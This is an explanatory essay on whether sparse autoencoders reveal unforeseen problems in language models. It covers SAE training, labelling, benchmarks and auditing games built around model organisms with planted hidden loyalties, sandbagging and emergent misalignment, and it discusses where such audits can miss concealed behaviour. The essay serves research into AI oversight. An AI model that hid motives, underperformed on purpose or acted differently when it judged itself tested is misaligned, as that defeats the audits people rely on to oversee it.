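# Whether sparse autoencoders surface unknown unknowns that targeted methods miss

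## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would count as finding an unknown unknown?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a large set of entries and reconstructs the activity from a few of them at a time. Many entries correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. Researchers don't specify in advance what the entries should represent. This has made SAEs attractive to people who check AI systems for unwanted behaviour, because most other methods require them to think of a problem before they can look for it.

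In direct comparisons, simpler methods have mostly beaten SAEs at detecting and steering concepts that researchers named in advance. The case for SAEs now rests largely on discovery. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are good at finding unknown concepts even if they are poor tools for acting on known ones. Safety researchers would most want to find unknown unknowns, meaning properties of a model or dataset that investigators had not listed as things to look for. Whether SAEs find any depends on how the method works and on what counts as one.

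### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, which typically has several thousand entries. Here, "neuron" loosely means one position in that list.

If each neuron stood for one thing, reading a model would be tedious but easy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose value is high when the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. When researchers raise that value, the output shifts towards blue things. Some neurons do behave this way, but many in large language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection.

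The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features (properties of the input) than there are neurons to hold them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. This interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together. Larger models have far more room for superposition, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* perpendicular directions,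 but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

If this picture is right, features correspond to directions in activation space rather than to individual neurons. An activation vector is then a sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and we can observe only the sum.

### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

An SAE is a way of estimating the directions from a very large number of such sums. Let *x* be an activation vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

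$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It compares *x* with one learned pattern per latent (a single entry in the dictionary), and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result, *z*, lists how active each latent is. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction (a column of the decoder matrix) by its activity and adds the results to reconstruct *x*. The *b* terms are learned offsets. The dictionary is the full set of directions, and it usually has several times more entries than *x* has numbers. Many papers call these entries "features", but *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latents" to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts the model is thought to represent, because the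 two may not match.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty equal to the total activity of all latents multiplied by λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. Penalizing the number of active latents directly would be preferable, but Barez and colleagues explain that this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training procedure can't use it to adjust the network. Designers also typically fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction.

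Gao and colleagues prefer a simpler rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss no longer needs the penalty. Dropping the penalty also avoids shrinking all activity values towards zero, including those that should be high.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose activation vectors have only two numbers, the dictionary has four latents, the encoder patterns equal the decoder directions, and all offsets are zero. The vector to encode is *x* = (1.3, 1.6).

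| Latent | Direction | Match with *x* | After TopK with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| Recipes | (0, 1) | 1.60 | 0 |
| Legal threats | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Sarcasm | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.08 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648), with a squared error of 0.0064. Adding 1.3 parts of French to 1.6 parts of recipes would have rebuilt *x* perfectly. But with a penalty of λ = 0.1, that code has a loss of 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29, while the legal-threat code has a loss of 0.0064 + 0.1 × 2.06, or about 0.21. The penalty favors few active latents, so the autoencoder represents *x* as "a legal threat" rather than "a French recipe". The example also shows why neurons are misleading, because the first number in the vector rises for both French text and legal threats.

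Real dictionaries are much larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Some latents in such dictionaries are dead, meaning they almost never activate. Up to 90% of latents were dead in some of the team's tests without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. Reconstruction is also imperfect, and when the team replaced the real vectors with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

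### From latents to labels

Training yields unlabeled directions and numbers. Someone has to work out what each latent responds to, and a dictionary has too many latents for people to do this by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely copied pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating words marked, and asked for a short description to use as the label. They estimated that a million labels would cost about $200.

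Researchers score a label by testing how well it predicts which passages activate the latent. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, a language model receives the label and fourteen shuffled passages: ten random ones, two on which the latent is most active, and two sampled in proportion to the latent's activity. The score is the model's accuracy in identifying the passages that activate the latent.

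Labels can be wrong in ways that matter for discovery. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the snippets that activate a latent most strongly are specific but fit only part of what it responds to, while labels based on snippets spread evenly over all activation strengths can be too broad to be useful. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which the label "stop" nevertheless scored well, so an investigator who read only the label would miss the negation. Some latents are also easier to understand by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. One example from Paulo and colleagues makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes mainstream labelling as prone to hallucination, and newer methods such as *SAEVerbalizer*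 (2026) train a language model to describe a latent from its direction, without example texts. A more basic limit, which Barez and colleagues point out, is that a model may use concepts for which people have no words, and a label can hardly convey those.

### From a dictionary to a short list

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The company Goodfire trained the dictionary, and 61,521 of the latents have labels. Reading all the labels would take about 85 hours at five seconds each. Goodfire removed what it called a significant portion of harmful features, which may explain the roughly 4,000 missing labels and would be a drawback for anyone looking for problems.

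Investigators therefore rank the latents, most simply by activation strength on a chosen set of prompts. In *AuditBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran 50 generic questions through the model under study and took the 50 most active latents at every token. This still left a lot of noise, mostly from punctuation, formatting and ordinary chatbot behavior, so they had a language model discard latents without specific content and drop any token position where the remaining latents shared no theme. The filter is sensible, but it relies on assumptions about what a problem looks like. Its instructions were to keep concerning, surprising or unexpected patterns and to discard, among other things, latents about a model's capabilities and limitations, so an unforeseen problem that appeared in those latents would never have reached the investigator.

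The other common method ranks latents by how much more often they activate in one dataset than in another. Jiang and colleagues compute the share of documents in dataset A that activate a latent, subtract the share in dataset B, and sort by the result. If the datasets contain two models' answers to the same prompts, the top latents describe how the models differ. This open-ended search is called model diffing. The researchers relabelled the top 200 latents to remove bad labels and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. In their set-up, a single "reader" model processes all the text, so the latents describe the text rather than the internals of the model that wrote it.

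Researchers can also compare a model's activity before and after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied why training GPT-4o on narrowly bad data, such as wrong advice, makes it misbehave broadly. From 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model by adding each latent's direction to its activations, and kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. The list can be cut this much because fine-tuning leaves most latents unaffected. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7–27% of latents shifted at all in four other models, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift.

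The OpenAI procedure started from a known misbehaviour, though. It ranked latents using prompts already known to bring out that misbehaviour, and its steering test measured the same misbehaviour. When the researchers ranked latents on the training data alone, the toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, which is encouraging. But they had no steering test that worked without knowing the misbehaviour, and they left open whether the approach could reveal misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen.

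### Methods that start from a stated target

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, using labelled examples, to detect one named concept. It computes *w·x + b*, where *x* is the activation, and classifies the concept as present when the value is high. There are several ways to get the direction *w*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) took the average activation on text from testing situations, subtracted the average on text from real deployment, and used the difference to detect whether a model represents itself as being under test. The paper did this with six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. The method is direct and takes little compute, and Barez and colleagues recommend supervised tools of this kind over SAEs once the target is settled. However, each probe is trained to detect only the concept that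 its examples were labelled for.

Semantic search uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The model also turns a query, such as "complaints about side effects", into a vector, and the search returns the texts whose vectors are nearest to it. Because this requires no labelled examples, an investigator can try hundreds of queries in an afternoon, but someone still has to think of each one.

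Direct prompting means asking a language model questions in plain words. To audit a model, the investigator chats with it, changes its system prompt and observes its responses. To study a body of text, the investigator gives the documents to another language model and asks what is in them. A prompt can be as narrow as a probe ("does this answer flatter the user?") or open-ended ("how do these two sets of answers differ?"). Prompting is only partly a targeted method, because an open-ended prompt doesn't name a concept to look for. It is also the strongest alternative to SAEs for discovery, and Jiang and colleagues used open-ended prompts as their baseline.

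### Three situations that people run together

Sometimes nobody has thought of the problem. Jiang and colleagues report that Tulu-3, an open language model, adds the phrase "I hope it is correct" in response to maths questions in a particular format. This quirk is harmless, but it is hard to imagine anyone putting it on a checklist. Any method that works through a checklist would miss an equally obscure but dangerous quirk, however carefully investigators applied it.

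More often, the problem is a familiar one, but nobody knows whether this particular model has it. Safety researchers have worried for years about models that flatter users or serve a hidden loyalty. An investigator can list such problems and test for each, but the list is long and each problem can take many forms. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question". That definition is reasonable for their purposes, but it is too broad for a claim about unknown unknowns because it covers these familiar problems as well as ones nobody has imagined.

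Some known problems, such as evaluation awareness, also lack clean labelled data. Researchers have no set of activations reliably labelled for whether the model represents its input as a test, so they build probes from text about testing and hope that it is close enough. A ready-made latent could be valuable here because it would reduce the need for labels, but it would not count as finding an unknown unknown, since researchers were already looking for evaluation awareness.

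Most of the controlled evidence concerns familiar problems. It comes from auditing games, in which organisers plant a problem in a model and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The altered model is called a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours that include opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Their investigator is a language model with a set of tools. Its instructions state that someone has inserted a specific misaligned behaviour, that the behaviour is reproducible and would matter in real use, and that ordinary refusals and reactions to standard jailbreaks do not count. The investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if at least one is correct.

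That is a fair test of search, but it is easier than a real audit, where the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The agent never has to decide whether the model is sound, and it isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. Investigators in an earlier game, built around a model with a hidden objective, also knew that they were looking for something planted. The limitation is partly built in, because organisers can only plant problems they have already thought of, even if those problems surprise the players.

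### What a convincing discovery would need

Four conditions seem reasonable. They are demanding, and a result that meets only some of them may still be useful for other purposes.

1. The property was not on the list beforehand. Ideally investigators write the list down before they start, because almost any finding looks foreseeable afterwards. The entries should also be specific enough to build a test from. "Misalignment" on a list would cover everything and exclude nothing.

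2. The dictionary pointed to it. The latent should have come up in a ranking before anyone suspected the property. If an investigator has a hunch and searches the labels for a matching word, the SAE has served as an index, and the search is as targeted as any other.

3. An independent test confirmed it. Labels are unreliable, so an active latent is only a lead. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check every response for each property that their method proposed, without using the activations. Steering is good evidence that a direction affects behaviour, but it relies on the same latent and does not show that the model behaves that way when left alone.

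4. Another method, given equal effort, missed it. "Equal" has to mean something definite, such as the same money, time or number of guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the same 25,000 tokens and ten guesses with every tool. They also ran it 16 times per model and tool, which matters because a single failure may just be bad luck. If the rival finds the property too, the SAE has still found something, and what remains to compare is reliability and cost.

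## Why expect a dictionary to find what targeted methods miss, and what might it leave out?

The argument for using SAEs in discovery starts from whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Someone who wants to detect mentions of dogs in a text, or to make a model less sycophantic (less prone to tell users what they want to hear), has already chosen the concept. Peng and colleagues call the concept an input in these tasks, which include unlearning, the attempt to delete a model's knowledge of a subject such as biosecurity. In discovery, the concept is the output, because the researcher doesn't know it beforehand. For example, they might ask what makes readers click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

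### From a named concept to a list of candidates

Peng and colleagues think that SAEs do worse than probes and prompting on named concepts for reasons that matter less in discovery. A rebuilt activation contains less information than the original, so a classifier that works from the latents has less information to use than a probe that reads the original activation. Prompting steers models well because developers train them to follow instructions. But neither probing nor prompting can easily produce a list of concepts that nobody has named. Even a concept bottleneck model, whose internal units are designed to stand for readable concepts, needs a person or a language model to write down the concepts before training.

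An SAE produces such a list, which is short enough to search and, Peng and colleagues argue, broad enough to be worth searching. The entries also have to be precise. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a language model writes a rhyming couplet, and a latent for "rabbit" is active before the model starts the line that ends in that word. This suggests that the model plans its rhymes. If the latent responded to all animals, it would be hard to tell planning from improvisation.

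An unreliable latent can still lead to a sound finding. Suppose a latent labelled "surprise" is more active on popular headlines but misses many surprising ones. Without relying on the latent, a researcher can have people or a language model mark which headlines express surprise, then check whether those get more clicks. When the latent is used for detection, however, its mistakes become errors in the answer. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws a similar distinction for image models, between testing for known concepts and finding patterns without specifying them first.

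In their 2025 preprint, Peng and colleagues concluded that successful uses of SAEs discover unknown concepts and unsuccessful uses act on known ones. In the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they acknowledge that SAEs also have potential with known concepts and cite increasingly positive results there, especially where cost matters. They also define "unknown" and add a section on alternative views. The revised position is easier to defend because one good result in detecting known concepts would no longer count against it.

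The point about errors is probably the strongest part of the argument, but it applies only to wrong candidates. Later tests can remove those from the list but can't add missing ones, so the case for discovery depends on how complete the list is. The information loss that hurts SAEs in detection matters here too, because an investigator can't discover a concept from a reconstruction that omits it. A failed probe shows up as low accuracy on labelled examples, but if a latent is missing, the investigator sees what they would see if nothing were wrong with the model.

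### How many known features does an SAE recover?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

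In the simplest version, all features were equally common. The SAEs' reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, yet the SAEs recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. Two popular designs each explained 71% of the variance in this version: BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a batch of activations at once, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most common.

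A dictionary can miss 91% of the features and still explain most of the variance, largely because some features occur far more often than others. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features, each present in more than about one activation in 40, make up about 60% of all feature occurrences. A feature that occurs three times in a million contributes almost nothing to the average error, so adding a latent for it barely lowers the loss.

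This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unknown unknowns, since a dangerous behaviour may well be rare. Investigators can choose prompts that trigger the behaviour more often, but the dictionary is already fixed by then.

The first version of the paper reported the 9% figure for SAEs in general, but in the revised version it holds for only three of the four designs. The fourth, plain TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to the simplified setting, because on real activations a trained TopK dictionary did little better than partly random ones. But that inference relies on the same benchmark scores that they argue are poor evidence of feature learning, so it seems unclear whether the simplified setting explains the advantage.

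Other artificial tests also favour TopK, but its results depend on how many latents it keeps active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a small TopK autoencoder recovered all 22 of the well-represented features with four active latents, 53% with six, and only 11% with 13, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features, many of them in hierarchies where a specific feature can occur only with a more general one. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

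Counting dead latents doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one method left only two latents dead and still had lower feature recovery.

### Partly random dictionaries that score well

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether trained SAEs beat dictionaries that could not have learned much. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents. The team then trained three handicapped versions alongside the normal one:

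- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that determine when latents activate stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives average scores for the BatchTopK design at one layer. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent can detect a named concept, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score comes from a test in which researchers copy latent values from one word to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it outputs for Paris.

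| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels were also accurate, averaging 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some latents in the constrained dictionaries had clear labels, such as one for words about kindness and positive traits.

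Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as random baselines matching trained SAEs. That slightly overstates the baselines' performance, because the summary takes the best baseline for each measure and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on all of them. The revised paper adds significance tests over three training runs and several models and layers. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though their advantage was often surprisingly small.

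How random the baselines are also matters. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given true feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint still allows a good deal of learning. The encoder also learns freely in both frozen-decoder versions, and it is arguably more important than the decoder for discovery, because investigators rank latents by when they activate. The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7.

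A high label score is still weak evidence of what the model under study has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights get label scores similar to those for trained models. A clean label may therefore describe a pattern in the text that any network would pass along. That would be harmless in a study of the text, but in an audit it could lead the investigator to pursue something the model never learned.

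Stricter tests do separate SAE latents from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to clinical trial protocols, scored each latent on passages written for a different latent's name. Accuracy should then be very low, and for SAE latents it was 2–4%. For random directions and single neurons it was 36–66%, because they are active on almost any text. But only 38% of the SAE latents had names that let a second language model identify the passages that activated them most strongly, and the share fell to 16% when the test included weak activations.

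There doesn't seem to be a direct rebuttal of *Sanity Checks*. The closest thing to a reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the measures themselves. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two single-latent probing scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline in the table is 0.03. This helps defenders of SAEs somewhat, because the test could miss a real advantage, but it isn't evidence that SAEs have one.

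Chanin's other results suggest that the field has few good measures of SAE quality. Only seven of 34 measures could separate four close variants of one SAE design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to feature recovery. Two other benchmark measures declined as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin couldn't check label scores against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

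Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. That seems right, and their work leaves discovery largely untested because none of these measures counts discoveries. A more direct experiment would give some auditors a trained dictionary and others a frozen one, then compare how many planted problems each group finds.

### Ways to lose a concept that the SAE could represent

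A dictionary can miss even a frequent concept because of feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept takes over cases that belong to a more general one. Absorption results from the training penalty that keeps few latents active. Suppose a model represents flattery about a user's code as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for flattery in general and one for flattery about code. Separate latents for the two directions would have a total activity of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the same vector with an activity of 1.41, which lowers the penalty.

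The SAE therefore tends to learn a "flattery about code" latent that already includes flattery, and the general flattery latent doesn't activate on those cases. An investigator who counts how often the general latent activates will undercount flattery, and can't tell this from the latent's label. The absorbed cases are still represented in the dictionary, but by a latent that the investigator may never examine.

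More training data does not seem to reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the measured absorption fraction for one design rose from 0.11 after 5 million tokens to 0.34 with the full training data. Label scores rose slightly over the same range, from 0.66 to 0.68, so someone who tracked only those would have thought the dictionary was improving.

The training text also affects the dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in experiments with a smaller Llama model, dictionaries trained on web text had interesting latents but transferred poorly to chat. Goodfire says this is because many latents that affect a chatbot's behaviour activate on special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, and web pages lack these tokens. A mixture of chat and web text gave a wider variety of latents,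 but far more of them were dead or very rarely active. Goodfire chose LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between people and chatbots. A behaviour that rarely occurs in those conversations is unlikely to get its own latent.

Audits add another mismatch because the organisers of an auditing game usually alter a model after somebody else has trained the dictionary on the original. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in finding models that deliberately underperform on tests, the investigators used a dictionary for the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B because training a new one for each model would have taken too much time and computing power. The old dictionary still works if the alteration makes existing features more or less active. If the alteration creates a new direction, the dictionary has no entry for it and can at best represent it through a combination of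 existing entries.

Labels and rankings can also combine to hide a latent. Goodfire found that its automatic labelling struggled with many of the most influential latents. These often activate on punctuation, special tokens or turning points in a response, and the labelling model described the token instead of the contextual information the latent carried. AuditBench uses Goodfire's labels for the 70B model. If those labels have the same weakness, filtering out low-level and syntactic latents, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, may remove some of the latents that matter most.

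Goodfire's dictionary for the 70B model has an average of 121 active latents per token, according to its model card. AuditBench ranks them and keeps at most 50, so more than half typically drop out before anyone reads a label. The agent can read only a limited number of labels, but this cut assumes that more strongly active concepts matter more, and a faint hint of a hidden motive might not be among the top 50.

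### What is missing from Goodfire's dictionary?

About 6% of the latents in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B (4,015) have no label. Jiang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the removal of "a significant portion of harmful features".

Goodfire's own pages only partly support this. The quoted phrase comes from the company's September 2024 post about its dictionary for the smaller Llama 3 8B. For the 70B dictionary, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 3.5%, compared with about 30% for their Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. On 65,536 latents, 3.5% is roughly 2,300, well short of 4,015. The figure includes dead latents, so the number removed for being harmful must be even smaller.

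Dead latents could explain much of the rest. The investigators in the sandbagging game reported that about 5.5% of the dictionary, or roughly 3,600 latents, were dead. That is more than Goodfire removed in total, so the two teams must have counted differently or Goodfire left many dead latents in place. Most of the missing labels may still belong to dead latents, which never had anything to describe.

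Goodfire removed toxic features before releasing the SAE, according to the model card. McGrath and colleagues say that most of the harmful features in these models concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, reflecting what people had typed into the chatbots in the training data. The company's safety page has a broader list, covering harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Some related latents survived, including one in this dictionary listed on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, with the label "provide harmful output".

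How much this matters depends on the audit. A filter for descriptions of crime would probably keep most latents relevant to AuditBench's planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties. But if an audit is checking whether a model helps with violent crime or encourages abuse, finding no suspicious latent would be poor evidence that the model is safe, because the filter targeted the latents most likely to reveal the problem.

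Some of the gap may be repairable. Neuronpedia offers its own automatic labels for the dictionary, which help when a latent is still in the released SAE but its description is missing. For latents that are no longer there, Goodfire invites safety researchers to request access, and anyone planning a serious audit with this dictionary should probably do so.

The dictionary also leaves things out because it covers only one layer of the model, layer 50. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The public files may also differ from the version Goodfire used for its labels. When the sandbagging investigators compared the most active latents from the downloaded dictionary with those from Goodfire's online service, the two lists overlapped by 50–80% on single conversations.

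### How much do the proposed remedies improve?

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to reduce absorption. They consist of several nested dictionaries trained together, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so its latents have to cover all of a general concept, including the cases that a more specific latent would otherwise take over. SAEBench found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on older measures but were substantially better at separating concepts, and that this advantage grew with dictionary size.

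Matryoshka SAEs don't seem to solve the problem of missing features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka had the lowest feature recovery, with an average similarity of 0.31 or 0.38 depending on the number of active latents. A developer who switches to it to reduce absorption may lose some coverage.

Wrong labels look easier to fix, because a label's predictions can be tested. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests and revises labels automatically. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then scores the label on seven measures and proposes a revision based on where the label did worst. One latent was first labeled as expressions of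 knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that its main trigger was informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the labelling model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure is based on only 60 latents. The original label competes against up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also revises labels to improve the same measures that later rank them. The French example shows that the method can correct a bad label, but the win rates are weak evidence that it generally improves labels.

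How the agent handles ambiguous latents may be more useful to an investigator. When several different labels fit about equally well, it reports all of them and marks the latent as responding to more than one thing. It did this for a latent that seemed to respond to medical research terms as well as to code and equations. With a single label, an investigator skimming a list would have seen only one of the two and had no reason to look further.

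The same system can also search for latents, but its user has to start with a request. In the safety example, the request mentioned explosives, so the agent gathered sensitive prompts and harmless controls and looked for latents that distinguished the two. This may find a latent that a search of the existing labels for "explosives" would miss, but the concept still comes from the user.

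## Do the losses to linear probes count against discovery?

Korznikov and colleagues could count missing features because they had made the features. With a real language model, researchers can instead name a concept they care about and check whether an SAE has a usable latent for it. Several teams did this on small open models in early 2025 and found that linear probes and other simple methods mostly beat the SAEs. Many researchers came to doubt SAEs because of these results, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited when it gave SAE research a lower priority.

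None of these tests measured discovery, because the researchers supplied every concept. The results are still relevant to discovery, since a person can find a concept in the dictionary only if the dictionary contains it in a recognisable form.

### Tests on 113 tasks and 500 concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes with an ordinary linear probe and four other methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some tasks are simple, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and others are harder, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the last token in one layer. The SAE probes were linear classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the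 two classes. The other methods used the original activations.

Each classifier's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improves results on fresh data when the method for each task is chosen by its performance on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average results were slightly worse than without SAE probes. The team had expected something like this because an SAE loses information. They hoped for better results with poor data, where a classifier built on a few meaningful latents might be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

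So the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. They also did worse than ordinary probes on most of the eight datasets in which the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent is inactive on the French phrase, a limitation its description doesn't mention.

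Some early results had favoured SAEs. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used each latent's activity on the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest activity anywhere in the text. The team then built a stronger ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a good baseline.

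*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each of four model layers. For detection, a language model wrote texts that contained each concept, along with difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For steering, the model under study had to answer ordinary instructions while including the concept in its answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and the presence of the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

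| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

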